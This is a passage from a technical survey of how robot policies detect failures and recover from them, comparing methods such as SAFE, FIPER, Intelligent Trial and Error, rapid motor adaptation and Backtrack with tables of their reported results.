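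| Rule and threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, separate limit at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run length |
| Both scores high, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, separate limit at each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Either score high, conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |

Requiring both scores to be high clearly reduced false alarms. But FIPER's main result, a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent, uses a separate threshold for each time step, which the conformal bound does not cover, for the reason given above. Römer and colleagues aimed for false alarm rates between 1 and 10 per cent, but these thresholds gave 35 per cent. Even the conformal band gave 16 per cent, because the test included successful runs in unfamiliar conditions and the training runs were reused for calibration.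 Römer and colleagues also chose the threshold type and the number of recent steps used by their results across these five tasks, so FIPER might do less well on new ones. They tuned the rival methods in the same way.

### Learning from labelled failures

The difference between an unfamiliar situation and a failure matters even more for vision-language-action models (VLAs), because people use them for tasks the models were not trained on. *SAFE* (2025) puts their success rates at up to 80 or 90 per cent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 per cent on new ones. Stopping at every new task would defeat the purpose of a VLA, and training a separate detector for each task would take too long.

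*SAFE* instead trains one detector on the VLA's internal activations and uses it for all tasks. The idea came from a plot of these activations during ten simulated household tasks. Activations from failing runs gathered in the same region, even when the objects and instructions differed. In one run, the activations entered this region only after the robot dropped a pot.

The detector is a small network that takes as input the activations from the VLA's last layer, just before the model turns them into actions. To train it, its developers run the VLA on several tasks and label each run a success or a failure, without marking when a failure began. In the simpler of two versions, the network gives each time step a value between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the sum of these values so far. Training raises the score throughout failed runs and lowers it throughout successful ones.

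The developers tested the detector on three VLAs in simulation and kept some tasks out of its training, such as three of the ten household tasks. They report the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. The simpler version averaged 81 per cent on tasks from its training and 78 per cent on new ones. Measures of unfamiliarity dropped more on new tasks. On one set of simulated tasks, a standard distance measure fell from 88 to 53 per cent, while *SAFE* fell from 90 to 85. The threshold still comes from familiar tasks, so the bound on false alarms does not carry over to new ones.

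Labelling a whole run as a failure has an obvious flaw. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the correct grasp counts as failure too. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, start from the same activations and the same labels but train the detector to find the moment when things went wrong. Suppose it gives a failed run the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and a successful run the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Training then applies two rules:

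1. The highest score in the failed run should exceed the highest score in the successful one by a margin, such as 1. Here the gap is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so there is a penalty of 0.5. To reduce it, training raises the failed run's peak and lowers the successful run's peak.
2. The failed run's average score after its sharpest rise should exceed the average before it, for example by 0.5. The sharpest rise is from 0.2 to 0.8. The averages are 0.75 after it and 0.13 before it, so there is no penalty.

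Neither rule requires the correct grasp at the start to have a high score.

Park and colleagues compared the result with earlier detectors on new tasks, using balanced accuracy.

| Policy and tasks | Park and colleagues | *SAFE* | logpZO | Action consistency | FIPER's entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 83% | 78% | 55% | 62% | 60% |
| π0, simulated household tasks | 89% | 80% | 68% | 49% | 61% |
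| π0.5, other simulated tasks | 71% | 64% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| π0.5, real robot arm, cubes | 91% | 80% | 66% | – | – |
| π0.5, real robot arm, kitchen | 97% | 88% | 84% | – | – |

The two detectors trained on labelled runs did best in most of these tests, even though Park and colleagues also let logpZO use failed runs. Their own detector raised alarms close to the moment that GPT-5.2 marked in the videos as the start of the failure. In simulation, Park and colleagues allowed false alarm rates of 15 to 25 per cent, far above the 5 per cent that Xu and colleagues aimed for.

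Tests on new tasks show that these detectors can handle new objects and instructions, but not that they would detect a new kind of failure. A dropped pot and a dropped cup may produce similar activations, but a robot with a slipping belt may produce activations that were not in any training run. In principle, detectors trained only on successes avoid this problem because they never learn particular kinds of failure.

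### Comparing actions with their effects

Scores that judge one observation at a time can miss a camera that has frozen on a normal image, because nothing in the image itself is unusual. In Huang and colleagues' tests on a surgical robot, logpZO detected a frozen wrist camera in only one of ten runs.

Their own monitor learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image normally changes in response to the robot's commands. It takes the last few images and the next four commands, waits for the robot to carry them out, and scores how well the resulting image fits. As in logpZO, the score is the distance from the centre of the noise, but the network also uses the earlier images and the commands. The monitor detected the frozen wrist camera in nine of ten runs. A version without the commands detected it in two, presumably because a still image is a sign of failure only if the robot should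 be moving.

Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on four tasks, including picking up a needle in simulation and pulling back artificial tissue with a real robot. The tests covered 20 kinds of failure, none of which the monitor had trained on. With the wrist camera, it detected 95.6 per cent of 320 failed runs, on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began, and raised false alarms in 2.5 per cent of 80 successful runs. At the same false alarm rate, logpZO detected 61.9 per cent of failed runs.

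These results depend on where the camera is and how the failures arose. With a fixed camera further away, the monitor detected only 46.2 per cent of failures. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the failures, for example by forcing the gripper open or covering the image with blood droplets. With the wrist camera, the monitor detected 98.7 per cent of these, compared with 87.8 per cent of the failures that the policy produced on its own.

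This monitor has to wait for an action's effect. In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to judge a proposed action before the robot carries it out. They first train a detector on runs labelled as successes or failures to estimate the risk of failure from the current camera images. In a failed run, the target risk rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so that early images, which often still look normal, count less. A second network predicts how the detector's internal summary of the scene will change if the robot takes the proposed actions. The detector then estimates the risk of this predicted scene, and the system raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

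Balanced accuracy averaged 80 per cent across four combinations of policies and simulated tasks. With OpenVLA, adding the prediction to the detector raised balanced accuracy from 74 to 77 per cent and moved the average alarm from 45 to 33 per cent of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100 per cent. With π0.5, balanced accuracy fell by one percentage point and the alarm came slightly earlier. The prediction therefore seems to improve timing more than accuracy. It depends on the proposed actions, because when Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, the balanced accuracy of the prediction alone fell from 76 to 67 per cent.

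They also ran the monitor on a real robot, where it reached 71 per cent for folding cloth, 90 per cent for stacking plates and 80 per cent for picking up cubes. Because the monitor recorded its alarms without interrupting the robot, these tests do not show whether a warning would have come early enough to prevent a failure.

### How the monitors compare

The table gives each monitor's results from its developers' own tests, except for the timing of *SAFE*, which comes from Liu and colleagues.

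| Monitor | Inputs | Training runs | Tests | Accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues | Observations for logpZO | Successes | 4 simulated and 2 real tasks | About 76% balanced in simulation, 74% on real tasks | On average before a successful run would end |
| Action consistency and video, Agia and colleagues | Sampled plans; video | Successes | Simulated and real mobile robots | Over 97% of failures detected | Quick for erratic behaviour; about 14 s per video answer |
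| FIPER, Römer and colleagues | Encoded observations; sampled plans | Successes | 3 simulated and 2 real tasks | 78% balanced | 30% of maximum run length, for detected failures |
| Surgical monitor, Huang and colleagues | Images and commands | Successes | 2 simulated and 2 real tasks | 95.6% of failures detected, 2.5% false alarms | 0.98 s after the failure begins |
| *SAFE*, simpler version | VLA activations | Labelled | 3 VLAs, new tasks | 78% chance of ranking a failed run higher | 38 to 72% of the run, counting misses as 100% |
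| Hide-and-Seek, Park and colleagues | VLA activations | Labelled | 3 VLAs, new tasks | 71 to 89% balanced in simulation, 91 to 97% on real tasks | Close to the start of the failure |
| ReAP, Liu and colleagues | Images and proposed actions | Labelled | 4 simulated settings and 3 real tasks | 77 to 87% balanced in simulation, 71 to 90% on real tasks | 41% of the run on average in simulation, counting misses as 100% |

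The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks, measures and permitted false alarm rates differ. Different teams can also get quite different results from the same detector. On the simulated household tasks with OpenVLA, Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent on familiar tasks and 78 per cent on new ones for the simpler version of *SAFE*, while Liu and colleagues measured 69 per cent. A lead of a few points in a single paper may therefore come from details of the set-up.

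A more accurate detector can also be slower to raise an alarm. In Liu and colleagues' tests with OpenVLA, FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP, 81 per cent against 77, but its average alarm came 81 per cent of the way through a failed run, compared with 33 per cent for ReAP. A robot stacking plates needs the earlier warning, but a late one may be enough for a robot folding a towel, which can start again.

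Of the designer's four entries, all these monitors learn the expectations from data. People still decide what counts as success, how many false alarms to accept and which runs represent normal conditions. The monitors leave the list of causes empty, since a high score can come from a crumpled towel, a blocked camera or a slipping gripper. Some researchers use vision-language models to explain failures in words, but the score alone supports only general responses such as stopping, backing up or asking for help.

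A hand-written check can still be better for a fault that is easy to foresee. Huang and colleagues concede this for the frozen camera, which their monitor took 1.7 seconds on average to detect. A few lines of code that compare each image with the previous one would probably find the fault sooner, and would also identify the camera as the cause.

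## Recovering from physical damage with and without a diagnosis

The failure detectors for robot policies raise an alarm without identifying the cause, but a robot may not need to know the cause to recover. Physical damage is a good way to test this, because researchers can remove part of a leg and measure how well the robot walks afterwards. A six-legged robot that has lost a leg still has enough legs to walk, but its usual gait may barely move it forward.

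A damaged robot can work out what its body now looks like and plan a new gait for it. It can also skip that step and try different gaits until one works. More recently, researchers have used simulation to train controllers that adjust to changes while the robot walks, without an explicit diagnosis or separate trials.

### Relearning a model of the body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that diagnosed damage by relearning its *self-model*. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) defines a self-model as a general-purpose representation of a robot's shape and structure that the robot can acquire at any time without human help. The 2006 robot had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured its body's tilt.

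Bongard explained to Scientific American why the robot had to manage with few movements. A planetary rover could not make hundreds of thousands of trials, because it "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff". The robot therefore did most of its searching in simulation:

1. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. A program searched for 15 body models that would have tilted in the same way. Quite different bodies can fit a single recording.
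3. The program looked for a movement about which these models disagreed as much as possible, and the robot carried it out.
4. The program revised the models to fit all the recordings so far. Steps 3 and 4 continued until the robot had made 16 movements.
5. The program used the most accurate model to plan a gait, which the robot then performed.

To illustrate step 3, suppose three models remain. If they all predict a tilt of 5 degrees when the robot lifts its front leg, that action will not help to choose between them. If they predict 2, 9 and 16 degrees when it stretches its right leg, a reading near 9 supports one model and counts against the other two. A technician chooses to measure the circuit at X for the same reason, but the robot has to move to get its reading.

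Before any damage, the robot started from random models and chose its movements, but it found the correct arrangement of its limbs in only 13 of 30 experiments. It succeeded even less often with random movements, in seven or eight of 30, depending on whether it revised its models between movements.

The researchers then started from the best of these models and removed the lower part of one of the robot's legs, leaving a piece 9.7 centimetres long. With chosen movements, the robot's estimate of this length was wrong by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres for the two versions with random movements. Using a corrected model, the robot planned a new gait and moved forward again.

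Relearning after the damage was easier than learning the whole body, because the program kept the arrangement of limbs it had already found. It changed only their lengths, so it could detect a shortened leg but not a seized joint.

### Trying gaits from a map

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) argue that robots should be able to recover from damage without diagnosing it. They wanted a robot to find a compensating gait much as an injured dog finds a limp that hurts less. In their view, recovery based on diagnosis often fails because the diagnosis is wrong or because nobody has prepared a suitable response to it.

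Before any damage occurs, their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, uses a simulation of the intact robot to build a map of many different ways of walking. The robot has six legs, and its gaits have 36 adjustable parameters. The map sorts gaits by the share of time that each of the six feet spends on the ground. The method rounds each share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so the map has 5⁶, or 15,625, cells.

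To fill the map, the program first simulates 400 random gaits. It then repeatedly picks a stored gait, changes some of its parameters at random and simulates the result for five seconds. It stores the new gait if the matching cell is empty or holds a slower gait. After 40 million repetitions, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits. The designers chose the six numbers and the measure of performance, but they did not have to list any kinds of damage.

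When the robot's performance drops by a set amount, it begins to test gaits from the map. After each test, the program updates the expected speed of every gait x:

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p)

P(x) is the simulated speed of x. The list m contains the measured speeds of the gaits tested so far, and p contains their simulated speeds. The vector k contains the similarity of x to each tested gait, and the matrix K contains the similarities among the tested gaits, with a small allowance for measurement noise. The formula corrects the estimate for a tested gait and changes the estimates for similar gaits in the same direction. On the six-legged robot, one test noticeably changed the estimates for about a tenth of the map.

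The robot next tests the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + 0.05σ(x), where μ(x) is the gait's estimated speed and σ(x) is the uncertainty of that estimate. It stops when the best speed it has measured is at least 90 per cent of the highest speed predicted for any gait.

As an invented example, suppose the robot has a small map of gaits and has lost its middle left leg. Gaits A and B both depend on that leg and have a similarity of 0.8. Gaits D and E have a similarity of 0.5, and all other pairs have a similarity of zero. If we ignore measurement noise, the formula multiplies a tested gait's error by its similarity to its neighbour and adds the result to the neighbour's estimate.

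| Gait | Speed in the map (m/s) | After trial 1 | After trial 2 | After trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.07 (tested) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.15 (tested) | 0.15 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 (tested) |
| E | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The robot tries gait A first because A has the highest speed in the map. A reaches only 0.07 metres per second, 0.25 less than expected, so the estimate for B falls by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. B was the second-fastest gait in the map, but the robot now skips it and tries C. C reaches 0.15, which is still less than 90 per cent of the 0.22 expected from D.

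In the third trial, D is slightly faster than expected, and the estimate for E rises by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. No gait now has an estimate above the 0.24 that D achieved, so the robot stops testing and keeps D, having avoided B without learning that a leg is missing.

Cully and colleagues tested the real robot in six conditions, with 40 runs in each. They compared the gaits it found with a standard hand-designed gait, in which three legs push while the other three swing forward.

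| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Median gait found (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot needed a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. It took between 3 and 16 trials in 90 per cent of runs, and reached the limit of 20 in only two of the 240 runs. The map was essential to this speed. When the researchers applied the same kind of search directly to the 36 parameters in simulation, it did not find working gaits.

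The map's six numbers correspond to the six legs, so low estimates for every gait that uses the middle left leg amount to evidence against that leg, which could be considered a hidden diagnosis. But the method also worked when Cully and colleagues sorted gaits by the orientation of the robot's body, or by six measures drawn at random from a list of 63, so the results do not depend on describing gaits leg by leg.

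A more serious limit is that the map must contain a behaviour that still works. Cully and colleagues also tested an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin under each of 14 kinds of damage. The arm reached the bin in every run with 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs with the other two. For those two, the movements that would have worked were too different from anything in the map.

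### A diagnosis the designer cannot read

A walking robot that slips on oil may fall before it can finish one five-second trial. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed rapid motor adaptation for this kind of problem. They trained a neural policy that controls a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms and adjusts within a fraction of a second to changes in the robot's load, its motors or the ground.

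The training takes place in simulation, where the program knows everything about the robot and its surroundings:

1. An *encoder* network receives 17 numbers, which describe the robot's load, the strength of its 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. It compresses them into eight numbers.
2. The policy receives these eight numbers along with the robot's current state and its previous action. The encoder and the policy learn together by reinforcement learning, so the eight numbers come to contain whatever helps the policy walk.
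3. A third network, the *adaptation module*, learns to predict the same eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's states and actions.

On the real robot, nobody can supply the 17 numbers, so the adaptation module takes the encoder's place. It can do this because the joints respond differently to the same command when the load or friction changes. The module updates its estimate 10 times a second, while the policy acts 100 times a second. The parameters of both networks stay fixed.

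When the robot stepped onto an oily plastic sheet, some of the eight numbers changed, and the robot crossed in 90 per cent of the runs. The numbers stayed changed while it was on the oil, even after its steps had become regular again. They work like a diagnosis in that they reflect a lasting cause, not just a stumble. However, an engineer cannot look up what each number means, because nobody assigned it a meaning.

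Kumar and colleagues compared this hidden summary with an explicit diagnosis in simulation.

| Information the policy receives | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| True hidden summary, available only in simulation | 76.2% |
| Hidden summary estimated from recent motion | 73.5% |
| None, but trained to cope with all conditions | 62.4% |
| Explicit estimates of load, friction and motor strength | 56.5% |

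The explicit estimates led to worse results than no information at all. One probable reason is that different causes can have the same effect. A heavy load and weak motors both make the legs sag, and the policy should push harder in either case. Recent motion may not reveal which cause is present, so a network that has to identify the cause will often be wrong, but the policy doesn't need the distinction to keep the robot walking.

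The distinction may still matter for other decisions. A robot carrying a heavy load should perhaps put some of it down, while one with failing motors should go back for repair. The hidden summary leaves out such differences if they did not affect walking in training.

The experiments also cover only mild changes to the body. In training, each motor's strength varied between 90 and 110 per cent of normal, and the simulated tests went only slightly beyond this. The experiments give no evidence that the robot could walk with a dead motor.

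### Faults as part of the training

Later researchers added such faults to the simulation. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes a shift in work on four-legged robots, from searching for a new gait after damage to training the policy with faults.

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a 68-kilogram robot. A small robot can often compensate for a weak leg by taking quick steps, but a heavy one has less spare motor power and cannot step as fast. During training, the simulator weakens joints or cuts their power at random moments. The critic, which evaluates actions during training, receives a list that marks each joint as healthy or faulty. It compresses this list and other information into a summary, and the policy learns to reproduce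 that summary from the robot's recent movements.

The policy also controls how fast the legs step, and the reward does not specify what the faulty leg should do. Some earlier methods penalised any contact between an impaired leg and the ground, which discouraged the robot from using whatever strength the leg had left. Gravina and colleagues tested their policy on uneven ground in simulation and on flat ground with the real robot. In simulation, they gave the policy the height of the terrain, which a robot outdoors would need to get from cameras or laser scanners.

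Other systems diagnose the fault explicitly. Gravina and colleagues describe some that estimate the fault in a separate module and pass the estimate to the policy, and others that train separate policies for healthy and faulty robots and select between them. An operator can read an explicit estimate, but in both kinds of system, someone had to decide which faults to simulate. *FT-WBC* (2026) notes that even the broader recent methods handle only a predefined range of faults, and only in walking. If the robot also carries an arm, a weak leg can limit the arm's reach, and the robot must balance while the arm moves.

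### Self-models since 2025

Work on explicit body models has also continued. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra, 2025) presents a method for identifying the missing parts of a six-legged robot with a single cheap motion sensor on its body. The method describes the robot by a list with a 1 for each leg segment present and a 0 for each one missing. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, searches for the list whose simulated walk best matches the recorded one. For a robot with three segments on each of six legs, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, such lists, but only 4⁶, or 4,096, describe possible bodies, because a leg that loses a segment also loses everything below it.

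The method takes less than ten minutes, and the team tested it with recordings from slopes, sand and rocky ground. Sensor noise and slipping can make a wrong body fit the recording better than the right one, so the program first filters out rapid vibrations. Bongard and colleagues chose special test movements, but Farghdani and colleagues have the damaged robot walk with its normal gait, since unusual movements might damage it further. This is safer but may provide less information, because two kinds of damage could look alike in a normal walk and different in a test designed to separate them.

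Robots can also learn body models from camera images. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur, image noise and cluttered backgrounds made existing methods perform much worse, including at recovering from damage. Removing the noise and separating the robot from the background restored performance to nearly its normal level. A robot that has just had an accident may well have a dirty or shaking camera, so this weakness could appear just when the robot needs a new model.

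In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) show that a self-model can be useful without identifying the damage correctly. They built a soft robotic wrist whose actuators are plastic lattices that can keep working with some links cut or melted. The wrist estimates the forces on it from how its actuators deform, so any cut makes these estimates wrong.

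The team listed 54 possible places for a cut or a burn on each actuator. With damage at up to three of these places, there are 26,290 possible states, far too many to test. They recorded about six hours of data, mostly from actuators with no damage or a single cut, and trained networks to predict forces for different kinds of damage. After new damage, the program compares the predictions for several typical damaged states with known forces, such as the weight of a reference object, and finds the weighted combination of predictions that fits best.

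This takes seconds, and it reduced the error measure used in training by 90 per cent. It also worked after the team repaired an actuator with glue, a condition that was not one of the 54 entries. A mixture of familiar kinds of damage can therefore describe an unfamiliar kind well enough to predict forces, even if the mixture matches no real actuator. The wrist still needs an object of known weight to calibrate itself.

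A robot can also get its diagnosis from an outside source. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) feeds a description of the damage, such as a punctured tyre or a broken axle, into a model that predicts how a vehicle will move. With a correct description, the vehicle can adapt its model without trials. In these experiments, the description came from the simulator's record of the vehicle's condition, but a real vehicle would need sensors, an inspection or a person to supply it.

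### When a robot can do without a diagnosis

The three older systems differ in what their designers had to supply.

| | Body model of 2006 | Map of gaits | Rapid motor adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Tilt predicted by the body model | Speed stored in the map | None stated |
| Possible causes | Changes in limb length | None | Loads, surfaces and motor strengths varied in simulation |
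| Available repairs | Gaits planned on the new model | About 13,000 stored gaits | Whatever the policy learned |
| Selection rule | Best gait on the most accurate model | Highest estimate, with a bonus for uncertainty | Learned |

Cully and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a robot can recover without a diagnosis if trials are quick and safe. On a laboratory floor, a bad gait wastes only eight seconds. A diagnosis might not have saved any movement, because diagnosis also takes physical tests. Bongard and colleagues' robot made 16 test movements to find its damage, twice the median number of trials with the map, although the two robots are too different for an exact comparison.

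The argument for trials weakens quickly as they become more dangerous. If each trial carries a 1 per cent risk of a fall that ends the mission, a robot has a 92 per cent chance (0.99⁸) of surviving eight trials. At a 5 per cent risk per trial, that chance drops to 66 per cent. A heavy robot or one on a steep slope may well face such risks, and a damaged robot is more likely to fall than a healthy one.

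Even safe trials can mislead. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) simulates a six-legged robot that has lost a leg, lost the lower part of one, or had both joints of a leg lock. The robot can try up to ten of 24 gaits. It is not returned to its starting position between trials, so a stumble in one affects the next. Each trial begins with a test of only 0.75 seconds, and a gait that works for that long may fail later.

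Kim scored the final gait from 0 to 1 for its speed, direction, energy use and stability, relative to the undamaged robot. Across 108 tasks, Kim's method scored on average 0.106 higher than a trial-and-error method modelled on Cully and colleagues' work, and 0.086 higher than keeping the default gait. The trial-and-error method therefore scored about 0.02 lower than keeping the default gait, and it left the robot with a very poor gait, scoring 0.05 or less, in about 10 percentage points more of the tasks. Kim gives no margin of error for these two differences, and the trial-and-error method differed from the original, which had thousands of gaits and five-second trials. Still, the result suggests that a few short trials can leave a robot no better off than before.

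A simple precaution is to keep the original gait as an option. *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for damaged soft robots, gives every method nine trials and lets it fall back on the original gait if no trial produces a better one. However, Zhang resets the robot before each trial, which makes the measurements easier to compare than they would be in the field.

Kim's method had an advantage over the trial-and-error method because it received information about the damage. It uses this information, along with earlier simulations of damaged robots, to predict how well each gait will last. But it is unclear how much the diagnosis contributed, because Kim's tests during development gave the clearest support to another part of the method, its caution about uncertain predictions. Running the same method with a missing or wrong description of the damage would help to settle this.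 Even with the description, scores stayed low when the robot had lost all or part of a leg.

A robot can adapt without trials or an explicit diagnosis if its designers sampled the relevant changes in training. Rapid motor adaptation supports this for loads and slippery ground. But designers still need a list of possible causes, because it determines what the simulator varies. The method also has to be part of the policy's training from the start, because engineers cannot add it to a finished policy that has no input for the hidden summary.

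A diagnosis is also more valuable if the robot has several uses for it. Avtges and colleagues distinguish between self-modelling and adapting the controller directly. A robot that finds a new way to walk by trial and error has solved one task, and the result may be of little help when it needs to climb or carry something. A corrected body model can be used for all of these tasks, and it can help an operator identify which part to replace.

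The hardest case is a change that nobody sampled, in a place where trials are dangerous. Suppose a falling rock bends a rover's leg on a steep slope. A good body model would be most useful here, because the rover could test gaits in simulation before moving. But the model must represent a bent leg. Farghdani and colleagues' list can only mark segments as present or missing, and Bongard and colleagues' program could only change the segments' length. Either method would return the closest body it could describe, and a gait planned for that body might tip the rover over.

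The rover would therefore need some sign that its model is wrong. Bongard and colleagues found that their robot's models tended to be less accurate when they disagreed more, but the correlation was only 0.43. Competing models can also agree and still be wrong if none of them can represent the damage. In that case, a large remaining gap between predicted and measured tilt would be a better warning, and the safest response would probably be to stay still and call for help.

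## Choosing a recovery for a frozen robot policy

A robot that runs on a frozen vision-language-action model (VLA) cannot use rapid motor adaptation, and it is usually undamaged anyway. It fails by missing a grasp, dropping something or knocking an object over. A detector such as *SAFE* can raise an alarm when this happens, but the robot still needs a way to recover.

A repair layer can move the arm back, change the policy's input, add a correction to the policy's output, or hand over to another controller. Moving the arm back requires no information about what went wrong. The other options usually require choosing among several repairs, and a bad choice can be as useless as no repair.

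### What policies recover from on their own

Some policies already recover from many disturbances, and a repair layer has to improve on that. In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks each. They disturbed each run once, usually around the time of a grasp, by moving the gripper 4 to 10 centimetres, shifting an object 1 to 6 centimetres, or tipping it over.

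| Policy | Success without a disturbance | Success with a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 73.3% | 26.9% |
| MolmoAct | 86.8% | 48.3% |
| UD-VLA | 91.3% | 56.3% |

If a disturbance never turns a failure into a success, UD-VLA completed about 62 per cent of the runs it would have completed without the disturbance (56.3/91.3). Diffusion Policy completed 37 per cent. These figures probably overstate recovery, because some runs may not have needed it after a shift of 1 centimetre.

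Policies gain little from extra time. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tested three VLAs on LIBERO-Long, the suite with the longest tasks. The usual limit of 520 steps is as few as 15 steps more than the longest demonstration, so a robot that makes a mistake has almost no time to correct it. Doubling the limit raised success rates by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. One of the policies, π0-FAST, rose from 83.0 to 85.3 per cent, so about one in seven of its failed runs needed only more time.

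### Reversing the arm and trying again

After a mistake, both the arm and the objects may be in positions that the policy rarely saw in training. Putting an object back is a manipulation task in its own right, and the robot may fail at that too. The arm is easier to put back because the robot can retrace its own movements. Landeg and Tambe's method, Backtrack, does only this:

1. While the policy is working, a program records how far the arm actually moves at each step. It does not record the commands, because the arm may not have followed them. If the policy commands the arm to move down 2 centimetres and the table blocks it, reversing the command would undo a movement that never happened.
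2. A small network of the same kind as the *SAFE* detector estimates the probability that the run will fail. It learns from thousands of the policy's own runs and adds less than 1 per cent to the number of parameters.
3. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the program pauses the policy and replays the recorded movements in reverse. It reverses the gripper's actions too, so the gripper opens again if the arm goes back past a grasp.
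4. The arm stops after a fixed number of steps, such as 50, or when the estimated probability of failure has dropped far enough. The unchanged policy then takes over again.
5. The program ignores further alarms for 50 steps, so that it doesn't immediately retreat again, and it allows at most three retreats per run.

The second attempt may succeed because the arm returns only approximately to its earlier position, because the objects have moved, or because the policy samples different actions. Landeg and Tambe did not separate these explanations.

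Each policy was tested in 2,500 runs on LIBERO-Long across five random seeds, three of which were also used to choose the settings. All runs had the doubled time limit, and retreats counted towards it, so the gains below are in addition to those from extra time.

| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Gain in points (95% interval) | Gain on the two other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 7.4 (4.5 to 10.3) | 7.2 |
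| π0.5 | 94.7% | 1.6 (0.1 to 3.1) | 0.7 |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 7.1 (5.9 to 8.3) | 7.4 |

The gains for SmolVLA and π0-FAST held up on the seeds not used to choose the settings. For π0.5, the gain dropped to 0.7 points, or seven extra successes in 1,000 runs, so the evidence that Backtrack helps this policy is weak. Backtrack's effect was smaller on the three suites with shorter tasks. Averaged over all four suites, the gains were 3.4 points for SmolVLA, 0.8 for π0.5 and 1.7 for π0-FAST.

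Missed failures do not explain why the gains aren't larger. With SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long, 31.6 per cent of the 2,500 runs failed, but only 23 runs failed without an alarm. A perfect detector would therefore barely lower the failure rate. The robot retreated at least once in 42.6 per cent of runs, and about 72 per cent of those runs still failed. With π0-FAST, only about 23 per cent of the runs with a retreat failed, partly because many of its alarms came in runs that would have succeeded anyway.

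The best settings also differ between policies. With π0-FAST and an alarm threshold of 0.90, retreats of 25 to 100 steps raised success by 7.1 points, but retreats of 50 to 150 steps with a slightly different stopping rule raised it by only 0.8. With π0.5, the longer retreats lowered success by 1.9 points at the same threshold. One possible reason is that long retreats after frequent alarms use up the time the policy needs to finish.

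Landeg and Tambe tried twelve settings with SmolVLA in a second simulator, MetaWorld, and all of them raised its success rate from 72.3 per cent, by 2.4 to 5.2 points. They also used the simulator to return the arm instantly to its earlier position, which a real robot could not do. This raised success by 5.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for a physical retreat. The physical retreat therefore lost around half the possible benefit because it is less exact, takes time, or both.

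Landeg and Tambe tested Backtrack only in simulation. On a real robot, the arm may drag a cable or push a cup further away as it reverses. The method also can't help when the robot needs a different strategy. If a can has rolled behind a box and the policy only knows how to grasp from the front, the robot will return to its earlier position and fail in the same way.

### Aiming for an earlier picture of the future

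Some VLAs generate an image of what the scene should look like a little later, and then choose actions that lead towards it. This gives a repair layer an input it can replace. After a mistake, such a policy generates its next image from an unfamiliar scene, and the image may be a poor guide. Shin and colleagues' method, B2FF, replaces it with an image that the policy generated before anything went wrong:

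1. Before the robot moves, the policy generates 12 images in a row. It makes the first from the initial scene and each of the others from the one before.
2. When something goes wrong, the program selects five of these images as candidates. One shows the stage just before the current one, one the current stage, and three show later stages. The robot can therefore go back, try again or skip ahead.
3. A small network scores the candidates, and the program gives the policy the one with the highest score as a fixed goal.
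4. The policy works towards this goal for five short sequences of actions and then generates its own images again.

To train the scoring network, Shin and colleagues created 400 failures in simulation and tried every valid candidate after each one, which took up to 2,000 trials. The network learned from the results which image was likely to lead to success. Neither the network nor its training labels require the failure to be named.

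The table compares ways of choosing the goal image for UD-VLA by average success over 480 disturbed runs. In each run, the repair started when the disturbance occurred.

| Goal image after the disturbance | Success |
|---|---|
| No repair | 56.3% |
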